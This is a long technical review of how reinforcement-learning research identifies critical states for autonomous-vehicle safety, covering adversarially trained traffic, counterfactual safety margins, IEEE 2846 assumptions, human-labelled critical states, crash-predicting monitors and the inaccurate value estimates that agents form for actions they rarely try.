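In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained the surrounding traffic to test the car. The simulated vehicles normally behave like the drivers in large recorded datasets. A learned policy decides when one of them should do something dangerous, such as cutting in. Crashes are so rare that ordinary reinforcement learning gets almost no useful signal from the data, so the team discarded the uncritical states and joined up the rest. A state s is uncritical if

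q(s, a) = v(s) for every action a

where v(s) is the expected value of the state and q(s, a) is its expected value after action a. This has the same form as a criticality of 0 on Spielberg and Azaria's scale. Here, however, the actions belong to the other vehicles, and the value is the tested car's probability of crashing within a fixed time. In practice, the team used a deliberately high estimate of the crash probability over the next second.

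Discarding uncritical states does not bias the learning. On average, such a state contributes

v(s) × Σ ∇π(a|s)

to the update of the policy, where ∇π(a|s) is the direction in which the policy's parameters would have to change to make action a more likely. The action probabilities always add up to 1, so these terms cancel and the average contribution is 0. Any single sample from the state still adds noise, and the noise disappears when the state does.

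The first experiment put the tested car on a three-lane highway and let a neural network control the eight nearest vehicles. Every tenth of a second, each of these vehicles could take one of 33 actions, either a lane change to one side or the other or one of 31 levels of acceleration. The network received a reward whenever the tested car crashed. Discarding uncritical states removed 99.3% of the steps and 80.5% of the episodes entirely. The learning algorithm learned to cause more crashes when it trained on only the critical states, but made no progress when it trained on all the data.

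The second experiment estimated the car's crash rate. Only one vehicle at a time departed from natural behaviour, and the team weighted each crash as in the lane-change example. On a 400 m stretch of two-lane highway, the car crashed in about 3 of every 1,000 tests with trained traffic and 1.6 of every 10 million with natural traffic. After weighting, the estimate from trained traffic agreed with the one from natural traffic.

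| Simulated highway | Tests needed, natural traffic | Tests needed, trained traffic | Episodes discarded | Steps discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m, two lanes | 190 million | 91,000 | 95.7% | 99.78% |
| 4 km, two lanes | 29 million | 13,000 | 61.4% | 99.79% |
| 25 km, three lanes | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 8.8% | 99.76% |

The 25 km trips are about as long as an average American commute. More than 90% of them contained at least one critical moment, but only about one step in 400 was critical.

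The team also drove a real car on two test tracks, where it reacted to virtual traffic. It needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million in natural traffic, which made testing around 100,000 times faster. To make the track tests practical, the team used simplified models of how other drivers behave, so the crash rates from these tests describe the simplified traffic.

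Mcity, the University of Michigan facility that ran one of the tracks, describes the discarded data as the long spans in which other people behave responsibly and as expected. The same filter would discard the empty road, because no other vehicle is close enough to affect the car. It would do so even if the tested car were about to swerve into the wall, since the crash would happen whatever other vehicles did. This makes sense for training the traffic, but a supervisor who used the filter would miss the swerve.

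If the traffic learned only from its own choices, it might never try a manoeuvre that causes crashes, and Feng and colleagues found that the estimated crash rate was then too low. They therefore collected the training data with a fixed rule that gave the dangerous manoeuvre a probability of 1% and divided the other 99% according to natural driving. The 5% share of random actions in the previous section has a similar purpose, but it spreads the extra probability over every action.

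### Recorded driving as a guide to the car's own actions

*Safety-Critical Scenario Generation Via Reinforcement Learning Based Editing* (2023) considers the choices open to the car itself. One version of its method groups recorded trajectories into a few typical ones, such as going straight on or changing lane to either side. The risk score depends on how many of these typical trajectories would avoid a collision. An extra vehicle in the next lane may leave the time to collision unchanged but remove one of the safe choices, so this score can detect the boxed-in car.

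On the empty road, all the typical trajectories are safe, and the hard turn is not among them. In the emergency, full braking may also be missing from the typical trajectories if the recorded drivers seldom braked fully. The collision then looks unavoidable, because every remaining choice ends in a crash. The method is meant to produce scenes in which the car has some way to avoid the collision, so it would presumably reject this one.

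People or models can also judge which alternatives are worth considering. *nuReasoning* (2026), a dataset of unusual driving scenes, labels plausible alternative actions as safe, suboptimal or unsafe and briefly explains each label. It includes only meaningful alternatives that are feasible in the scene, not every combination of steering and speed. A turn into the wall would count as unsafe, because leaving the drivable area is one of the listed risks, but it would be included only if a person or model first judged it a meaningful alternative.

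Recordings of ordinary driving contain few examples of what happens after a bad action, so a model trained on them may not learn to recognise danger. *RISE* (2026) compared identical driving models trained with and without CounterDrive, a set of counterfactual examples. It scored them on how well they ranked hazardous cases above safe ones, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. For hazards one to four seconds ahead, the models scored between 0.49 and 0.52 without the extra data and between 0.93 and 0.96 with it. The test cases were also counterfactual, so the result does not show how well the models would recognise other kinds of danger.

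Estimating a weight for the hard turn directly from recordings requires an enormous amount of data. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 hours of driving on empty roads, or 36 million decisions, without a single hard turn. If the turns occur independently, then at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as one in 12 million decisions, or one turn every 333 hours. A fault that occurs once in a billion decisions has only a 3.5% chance of appearing in the dataset.

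More driving data doesn't help if it comes from a different kind of driver than the one being assessed. Human drivers rarely swerve because they mistake a shadow for a concrete barrier, so an estimate based on recordings of human driving would give such a swerve almost no weight, even for a car whose camera software makes this mistake every week. Recordings of the automated car are better, but a software update can introduce a fault that none of them contain.

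Feng and colleagues use California's official 2021 reports to give a rate of about one disengagement per 50,000 miles for the best automated cars of that time. A disengagement occurs when the automated system stops driving and a person takes over. The rate alone doesn't show whether the car had swerved, braked unnecessarily or done nothing wrong, and critics consider it biased, so it can't be used to weight the hard turn.

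### The smallest departure from normal that causes a crash

Where nobody knows how often a mistake happens, one can still measure how large it must be to cause a crash. Zanardi, Censi and colleagues (2023), in *A Counterfactual Safety Margin Perspective on the Scoring of Autonomous Vehicles’ Riskiness*, start from a drive in which nothing went wrong. They replay it in a simulator, make the other road users behave worse, and increase the misbehaviour until the car has a collision. The counterfactual safety margin is the smallest intensity λ for which

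P(collision | λ) > ε

where ε is a small probability that screens out freak results. They tested five kinds of misbehaviour:

- Other drivers become more aggressive.
- They look away from the road for up to five seconds at a time.
- They ignore stop signs and red lights with a certain probability.
- They react late.
- They don't notice the car until it is within a certain distance.

On average, more misbehaviour meant more collisions, although in some cases a very large disturbance avoided one. The margin also distinguished good drivers from bad ones, shrinking when a simulated driver had a delay of 0.2 seconds or could see only 10 m. Speed had no marked effect on the margin, but collisions in faster traffic caused worse injuries.

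The method can work without access to the car's software, which matters to insurers and regulators. The evaluator gets a lower bound on the margin by having the car repeat its recorded path whatever other road users do, and an upper bound by calculating the car's best possible reaction.

On the empty road nobody can misbehave, so no intensity of misbehaviour causes a collision. Zanardi and colleagues give such cases a special value, meaning that the margin lies beyond the tested range. However, if the evaluator has the car's real software, a car that is about to swerve would hit the wall in the replay without any misbehaviour by others. If the evaluator only repeats the recorded path, on which the car stayed in its lane, the replay won't reveal the fault.

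*CounterScene* (2026), which generates dangerous test scenes, has the same limitation. It scores each nearby road user by how much danger their current safe behaviour is preventing, then changes the behaviour of the one with the highest score. It considers vehicles whose paths cross and vehicles that follow each other in a lane, and the empty road has neither.

Some evidence supports concentrating on other road users' mistakes. Zanardi and colleagues cite Waymo's first million miles without a human driver, during which its cars had 2 major and 18 minor contacts. They report that the few contacts in Waymo's early data were attributed to other road users. The data cover only one company's fleet up to January 2023, and a million miles is too short a distance to reveal most rare faults.

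The margin could also measure the car's own departures from normal driving. If the departure is a hard turn held for a certain time, the earlier calculation gives a margin of seven steps, or 0.7 s, on the empty road. In the emergency, normal driving means braking fully, and a single step without full braking causes the crash. This correctly ranks the emergency as more critical than the empty road, without estimating how often the car departs from normal driving.

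The empty road seems safe when we measure the departure in seconds, but dangerous when we measure it in degrees of steering error. Instead of varying the time, we could hold a steering error for two seconds before the driver corrects it at 4 m/s². For the same car, with 1.5 m to spare at 25 m/s, an error of about 0.18 degrees is then enough to reach the wall.

A small departure isn't necessarily likely. Drivers may look at a phone for several seconds more often than they ignore a red light. Zanardi and colleagues suggest estimating the likelihood of each misbehaviour from insurance claims and automated cars' recordings. Those sources have the same gaps as other driving data.

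### What a car may assume about others

An automated car also has to decide which dangers to prepare for while driving. If it allowed for everything pedestrians can physically do, it could hardly drive past a pavement. IEEE standard 2846 (IEEE, 2022) addresses this by specifying which assumptions developers must make about other road users in a set of common situations, such as limits on their braking, acceleration, sideways speed and reaction time. A late draft of the standard defines reasonably foreseeable behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

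The choice of limit makes a great difference. The working group's review of earlier studies found average walking speeds of about 1.5 m/s and a maximum of 12.4 m/s for someone running across an intersection. A pedestrian standing 3 m from the lane would reach it in 2 seconds at the average speed and in about a quarter of a second at the maximum.

Limits on braking have a similar effect on following distance. Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model sets minimum following distances from the laws of motion, and Zanardi and colleagues suggest measuring risk by how often a car violates them. Suppose two cars are travelling at 25 m/s, and the one behind brakes at 8 m/s² after a delay of half a second. German rules allow an automated car to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². Under that assumption, the car behind needs a gap of about 20 m. If it could assume a limit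 of 5 m/s², it would need less than 2 m.

These assumptions also concern other road users, so they do not make the empty road critical. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, which IEEE cites as a precedent, is closer to what is needed. It separates the automated car's ordinary actions from its exceptional ones by treating any braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre.

We could set a similar limit for steering and count only ordinary actions as plausible. This would remove the hard turn on the empty road, but it would also remove full braking in the emergency, where it is the only action that prevents a crash. The nine remaining actions all lead to a crash, so any measure that compares them only with one another gives 0.

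The solution is to average over the plausible actions but take the best value over all available actions. The empty road then scores 0 - 0 = 0, and the emergency scores 0 - (-100) = 100. A high score means that ordinary driving will not be enough, which is a good reason to warn a supervisor, although this particular car may still brake.

The rule still misses a car that swerves to avoid a shadow. IEEE states that the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the whole system. Its 2024 guidance on applying the standard covers how to find suitable values for the limits, which again apply to other road users.

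Foreseeability has a different purpose in law. It limits liability for harm to a reasonable scope, as Kraus, Boggess and colleagues note in *Towards Computational Foreseeability*. A manufacturer might not be liable for a fault that nobody could have foreseen, but a supervisor would still want to know about it.

### Disturbances at the worst possible moment

A worst-case method needs no frequencies. In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a driving agent together with an opponent that slightly distorts the agent's observations. The distortions lead the agent to choose the wrong acceleration, so the weighted actions here are the car's own. Because the opponent was trained only to cause a crash and could act at no more than five moments in an episode of up to 30 steps, it had to learn which moments were critical.

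The agent received a reward for speed and a penalty for crashing. Disturbed moments were rare, so the team stored them separately and drew half of each training batch from them. They also limited how much the agent's action probabilities could change when its observations were distorted.

The test was a left turn across traffic at a simulated intersection, with the agent controlling only its acceleration. The table compares the agent's collision rate with the lowest rate among six other methods.

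| Size of disturbance | Wei and colleagues' agent | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 3.7% | 31.8% |
| 0.05 | 4.4% | 50.5% |
| 0.07 | 38.7% | 61.3% |

Wei and colleagues summarise this as a reduction of at least 22.66%. That figure is the gap in percentage points under the largest disturbance, where the relative reduction is 37%. Without disturbances, neither their agent nor one trained by proximal policy optimization had any collisions, but their agent drove more slowly, averaging 11.0 m/s compared with 13.0 m/s. Some of the benefit may therefore come from general caution.

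The comparison also favours the new agent because it trained against this kind of opponent, and most of the others trained without one. A fairer comparison is with a version of the same method whose opponent could interfere at every step. When the team tested both agents under constant interference, the one trained on a few critical moments had a 26.83% lower collision rate but completed slightly fewer turns.

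On the empty road, this opponent would have little reason to act, because a wrong acceleration doesn't steer the car into a wall. Even if it could also influence the steering, its limit of five disturbances would keep it from crashing a competent driver, because the car's margin there is seven steps of hard turning. It would need seven disturbances to cause a crash on the empty road, but only one in the emergency.

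The number of disturbances needed for a crash is therefore another way to rank the two states. Unlike true criticality, it doesn't underestimate a sustained turn, because the opponent can choose the same direction every time. The opponent can also expose weaknesses that don't appear in any recording, but only those that its permitted disturbances can trigger. Wei and colleagues' opponent changes what the agent observes, so it would never produce a jammed steering motor.

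## Why critical states are hard to list in advance

In their 2022 paper, Spielberg and Azaria suggest how a designer might write a criticality measure for a self-driving car. They warn that a full list of critical traffic situations could become very long, and name only three categories:

- Weather, such as black ice or dense fog.
- Complex situations, such as left turns, complicated junctions and moments when nearby vehicles behave unclearly.
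- Dense traffic, including areas with many pedestrians or with children playing.

The straight road with no traffic does not fit any of these categories. The emergency with the stopped lorry doesn't either, since it can happen in clear weather on a simple road with only one other vehicle in sight. The categories describe conditions in which critical states are more common, but even in fog, a driver spends most of the time in states where small changes of speed or steering make no difference.

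Instead of writing a list, a designer could ask people to judge individual states, or calculate criticality from the agent's learned action values. Spielberg and Azaria define criticality as a person's estimate, so they accept that answers will vary from person to person. They also point out that rating every state during a long training run would be an enormous amount of work for a trainer.

### People checking a policy's critical states

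Huang and colleagues reduced the workload by taking the critical states from the policy and asking people to check them. In one of their examples, a car's list of states where stopping is critical includes a red light, a pedestrian on a crossing, and an empty crossing. One passenger might refuse to ride because the empty crossing shouldn't be on the list. Another might accept the ride but prepare to take over if someone steps into the road away from a crossing, because the list doesn't include that state.

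The first study tested whether people notice errors in lists of critical states. Seventy-two people recruited online looked at six positions from Pong and agreed that only two were critical, both with too little time left to recover from a wrong move. Each person then saw either one of five hand-made sets of critical states or only the statement that the agent wins 95% of its games. One set was correct, and the other four each contained a single error. One of these left out a critical state, one showed a wrong action in a critical state, and two included a state that was not critical, with the error mild in one and clear in the other.

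People reacted strongly to the wrong action. They trusted the agent less, were less willing to use it, and thought it needed more help. A missing or extra state made no significant difference to these ratings. People who had seen sets with a missing or extra state took control somewhat more often in the two critical positions, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.11). Huang and colleagues suggest people may have given the agent the benefit of the doubt because Pong is simple. Many people also intervened unnecessarily. Almost half of those who had seen the correct set took control in a critical position.

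In the second study, Huang and colleagues trained one policy for 10,000 iterations and another for 3,000 on a simulated highway. The two crashed at similar rates, once every 700 steps and once every 640, but the less trained policy failed in a few simple traffic scenes that the other could handle. Sixty people judged both policies. One group saw ten critical states from each policy, another watched a minute of driving, and a third saw randomly chosen states.

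The participants then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine traffic scenes. Those who had seen critical states gave significantly higher ratings for the worse policy, while the other two groups' ratings did not differ significantly between the policies. The critical-states group also agreed more with the better policy's choice of critical states. They rated the better policy higher on trust too, but this difference was not statistically significant.

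These results support showing people critical states, at least when the policy's mistakes involve other traffic. The method is much less useful for a car that is about to swerve on an empty road. Huang and colleagues reason that a supervisor should take control in states that she considers critical but that are not among the policy's critical states. They assume she has no reason to care which action the policy takes in states she does not consider critical. The empty road would probably be missing from both sets of critical states, so comparing them would not reveal the fault. In the driving study, people overwhelmingly left the car alone in the two scenes that Huang and colleagues had classed as uncritical.

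Huang and colleagues acknowledge that finding a missing state is hard, because people have to guess from a few examples what else the policy treats as critical. They also leave open whether to trust a policy that drives well but has strange critical states. They suspect that such a policy will fail somewhere outside its training conditions.

### Learning from people's labels

A model can learn to imitate human judgements, so people need to label only a sample of states. Du and Driggs-Campbell did this to improve a search for crashes. They argued that action values are a poor guide to danger, as the example of the boxed-in car shows, so they asked people to label states as dangerous or safe instead.

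The search runs in a simulator with 40 vehicles on a three-lane highway. A search algorithm controls the eight vehicles closest to the car under test and tries to make it crash. It also receives a reward at each step before the crash, which steers it toward drives with more dangerous behaviour along the way. Du and Driggs-Campbell compared three versions of this reward:

- a simple rule based on the distance to the car ahead;
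- the tested car's best action value minus its average action value;
- the danger predicted by a neural network trained on the human labels.

The network also estimates its own uncertainty. When it is unsure, the third version relies more on the distance rule.

The results were compared by counting how many states in each crash sequence broke Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules. The action-value reward gave only a slight improvement over the distance rule. Human labels raised the median share of unsafe states from 21% to 32% in one of two starting situations, and there was also an increase in the other. People also labelled the resulting drives as more dangerous, but this is weaker evidence because the search had been optimising for those judgements.

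The human labels therefore helped the search, but they measure risk rather than criticality. A person would presumably label a skid as dangerous even when the driver can no longer do anything about it, and would see an empty road as safe.

The network could not have learned about the hard turn in any case. Its input includes the positions and speeds of the five nearest vehicles and the actions of the cars, but not walls, and the car's five commands do not include a hard turn. More labels would not help unless the designer also added steering commands and roadside obstacles.

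### How far ahead a learning update looks

Spielberg and Azaria's varying-step algorithm looks ahead until the criticality of the coming states adds up to 1. It can be used to compare hand-written and learned criticality. An ordinary one-step update relies on the estimated value of the next state, so a wrong estimate makes the update wrong. Using the rewards from many steps avoids this, but includes the effects of later choices that the agent may not repeat.

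Suppose an agent passes through states S₀, S₁, S₂, S₃ and S₄, and has a choice of action only in S₃. If it updated the value of S₀ from S₁, and the value of S₁ from S₂, information would move back one state at a time over several attempts. The agent can instead update S₀ directly from S₃, because it can't change its route before then. Updating S₀ from a state after S₃ could mislead the agent, since it may choose a different action in S₃ next time.

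In this example the running total is 0 + 0 + 1, so the algorithm stops at S₃. Spielberg and Azaria preferred a running total to a threshold on each state because several moderately critical states can together matter as much as one highly critical state.

The method worked well where a person could easily write down the criticality. In the shooting game, the agent's choices matter only until it fires, so Spielberg and Azaria set criticality to 1 before the shot and 0 afterwards. The agent reached an average score of zero after about 100 games, while ordinary one-step learning took 1,500 games.

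In Pong, the hand-written function worked better than the variance of the agent's action values, averaged over five runs per method. The variance differed less than the hand-written function did between balls moving toward the agent and balls moving away.

Spielberg and Azaria divided the variance by the largest variance the agent had encountered, which may also have contributed. If one unusual state had 50 times the typical variance, a typical state would score only 0.02, and the algorithm would look 50 steps ahead before stopping. It would then behave much like a method that always uses the full return. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it.

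In driving, it is hard to hand-write a function that scores how critical each state is. A rule based on the distance to the nearest vehicle would score an empty road at 0, while one based on the distance to the nearest wall would give almost the whole journey a high score.

### Critical states that disappear during training

A list of critical states based on learned values can also change as training continues. In *The Evolution of Criticality in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Karpenahalli Ramakrishna, Mohan and colleagues (2025) tracked the variance of agents' action values in a maze and on a simulated highway.

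The maze has a narrow gap between two cliffs, which the agent must pass through to reach its goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of +10, and hitting a cliff gives -1. The gap is 0.3 units high and each move covers 0.5 units, so moving up or down inside it always ends on a cliff. Without discounting, two of the four moves there are worth up to 10 and the other two are worth -1, so the variance of their values is about 30.

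The team trained five agents with each of two exploration schedules. One schedule reduced the share of random actions at a fixed rate. The other, called adaptive, reduced it only when the agent's average reward improved. Both groups eventually earned about the same reward, but on maps of the maze, the gap continued to stand out as critical under the adaptive schedule and faded over time under the fixed one.

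The true difference in value between a safe move and a fall does not shrink as the agent improves, so the fading values in the gap suggest that the agent's estimates had worsened. However, the maps use normalised scores, so the fading may partly reflect changes elsewhere in the maze.

Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of the agents' experience. Both groups visited the gap about 6,000 times, so the number of visits does not explain the difference. But the agents on the fixed schedule kept trying the fatal moves until about episode 750, while those on the adaptive schedule mostly moved left and right. The agents that later lost the distinction therefore seem to have had more experience of falling. Trying bad actions early in training may not be enough if later updates overwrite what the agent learned, although the experiment does not establish this.

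The team measured variance in four hand-made highway scenes in which other vehicles left the car little room. Under the fixed schedule, variance rose until about episode 1,000 and then fell in all four scenes, even while the agent's driving kept improving. Under the adaptive schedule, it fell in only one scene, after episode 1,500.

Part of this decline could reflect a real drop in criticality, since a better driver can recover from a bad lane change. The study does not separate this effect from forgetting. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues also warn that a high variance may reflect uncertain estimates rather than criticality. In either case, a designer who calculated the list at episode 1,000 would get higher scores for the same four scenes than one who waited until training ended.

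### Predicting crashes from patterns of action values

Action values can be useful for prediction even if they are inaccurate. In *SMARLA*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) trained a monitor to recognise patterns in these values that tend to come before a crash. The monitor receives no information about the road.

In the highway test, the agent has five actions. The monitor rounds each action's value to a multiple of 0.2 and treats states with the same five rounded values as identical, which reduced 115,730 recorded states to 136 groups. A classifier then learned from 4,000 recorded drives, 222 of which ended in a collision. During a new drive, the classifier estimates the probability of a crash from the groups that have appeared so far. The monitor raises an alarm when the upper end of the estimate's 95% confidence interval reaches 50%.

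In 1,000 test drives, 59 ended in a crash. The monitor predicted 40 of these crashes and raised 46 false alarms. These counts would mean that slightly fewer than half of the alarms came before a crash. Zolfagharian and colleagues report a precision of about 97% from the fifteenth step, but this average is weighted mostly toward the safe drives. A monitor that never raised an alarm would be right in 94% of the drives.

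When the monitor raised a correct alarm, an average of 45% of the drive remained. The drives were short, so that left only about three steps, and in the worst case one. The monitor did better in two simpler control tasks, balancing a pole and driving an underpowered car up a hill, where it caught every safety violation.

Learning from recorded crashes gives the monitor an advantage over a formula such as variance, because the agent's values do not have to be correct as long as they look different before a crash. But if the agent rates all its actions about equally on an empty road, whether it is about to hold course or swerve, the monitor treats both cases as the same state. The monitor also ignores any pattern of values that never appeared in the training drives. The team considered stopping the agent when this happened, but chose to let it continue because unfamiliar patterns were rare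 in their tests.

### The values of actions an agent rarely tries

Every measure based on action values needs an estimate of the hard turn's value, but a trained driving agent almost never turns hard on an empty road. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which an agent always takes the same action in a state, so it observes the reward for only that action and learns nothing about the alternatives.

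The estimate for an untried action then depends mainly on its starting value. Learning algorithms almost always start their estimates near zero, and most update each action separately (Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions*). In the empty-road state, zero is also the correct value for the nine safe actions, so before its first crash the agent rates the hard turn as equally safe.

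Suppose each attempt moves the estimate 10% of the way toward the observed return, which is the learning rate Spielberg and Azaria used in their simpler games. In the table, we again assume that a single step of hard turning causes a crash.

| Hard turns tried | Estimated value | Range | Variance | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | -10 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 10 | -65 | 65 | 382 | 6.5 |
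| 22 | -90 | 90 | 731 | 9 |
| Correct value | -100 | 100 | 900 | 10 |

An agent that acts at random makes the hard turn in one decision out of ten, so it can learn from the turn early in training. An agent that starts by imitating careful human drivers may never make the turn.

A neural network does not need 22 crashes on every stretch of road, because it applies what it learns to similar states, but it can also generalize incorrectly. Nagarajan and colleagues propose a method that deliberately shares values among the actions in a state. With ten actions and their usual setting, the simplest version of the method changes the value of the chosen action by 13 units and the value of every other action by 12. If holding course turns out better than expected, the value of the untried hard turn rises almost as much.

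The method improved overall performance across 57 Atari games and widened the gaps between action values, so sharing does not generally hide differences that an agent has experienced. But if the agent has never tried an action, it has no experience with which to correct the shared value.

Good driving does not show that these estimates are right. In *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching tool with a small grid world, the learned policy chose a best action in 98.5% of states on average, and the value errors were concentrated in states the agent rarely visited. This result concerns rare states rather than rare actions, but a rare action can lead to a rare state. For example, a hard turn puts the car sideways near a wall, a position a careful driver is hardly ever in. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), training error can fall almost to zero while the values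 remain inaccurate across the full range of states.

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of records and cannot try anything new. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that estimates for unfamiliar actions are more likely to contain large errors. Such errors can also spread because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a standard update uses the highest estimated value in the next state. If that value is too high and belongs to an action missing from the records, the update passes the error back to earlier states, and no later experience corrects it.

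For criticality, the differences between errors matter more than their size. If all ten values were 20 points too high, the range, the variance and best minus average would not change. *ADDQ* (2025) makes a similar point about learning, which goes wrong when an agent overestimates some actions more than others. Suppose the agent rates the hard turn at +20 and the nine safe actions at 0. Best minus average is then 18 instead of the correct 10, so the empty road is still rightly flagged as critical. But the agent now rates the turn highest, so a supervisor who looked up its preferred action would find the turn into the wall.

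A common remedy is to deliberately lower the estimates for unfamiliar actions, which *SMAC* (2026) calls pessimism. The hard turn would then correctly get a low value on a road between walls, but it would also get one on a dry salt flat, where it is harmless and equally absent from the records. Criticality calculated from these values would be high wherever drivers have behaved consistently, even where there is nothing to hit.

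State values near a wall are not easy to learn, even when crashes are frequent. In *ReBound*, Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) trained one-tenth-scale cars to race on indoor tracks, where the fastest line runs close to the walls. After a collision, a separate controller returns the car to the track and it continues. Most earlier methods nevertheless count a collision as the end of the drive, so the agent treats all later reward as lost. *ReBound* counts only the collision penalty and the recovery time.

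This choice can change the value of a crash considerably. If recovery takes two seconds at 20 decisions a second, and the discount factor is 0.99, the delay reduces the later reward by about a third instead of eliminating it. In simulation, the new method reduced errors in the estimated values near collisions, and the cars learned to drive faster. However, a full-size car with passengers can't be trained by letting it hit walls.

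A simulator can supply the missing experience by forcing the car to make the turn. For each of the 36,000 decisions in an hour of driving, it could restore the situation, hold each of ten actions for seven steps, and let the policy drive for the rest of a five-second run. This would take 18 million simulated steps, or about 15 seconds at the 1.2 million steps a second that Gigaflow reached in training. The method would also work for agents like Gigaflow's, whose critic predicts one return for each state rather than a value for each action.

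With accurate values for the hard turn, however, the range would again mark almost every moment at speed as critical. The forced turns do not show how often this car turns by mistake, and the simulator will not reproduce a camera error unless someone has programmed that fault into it.
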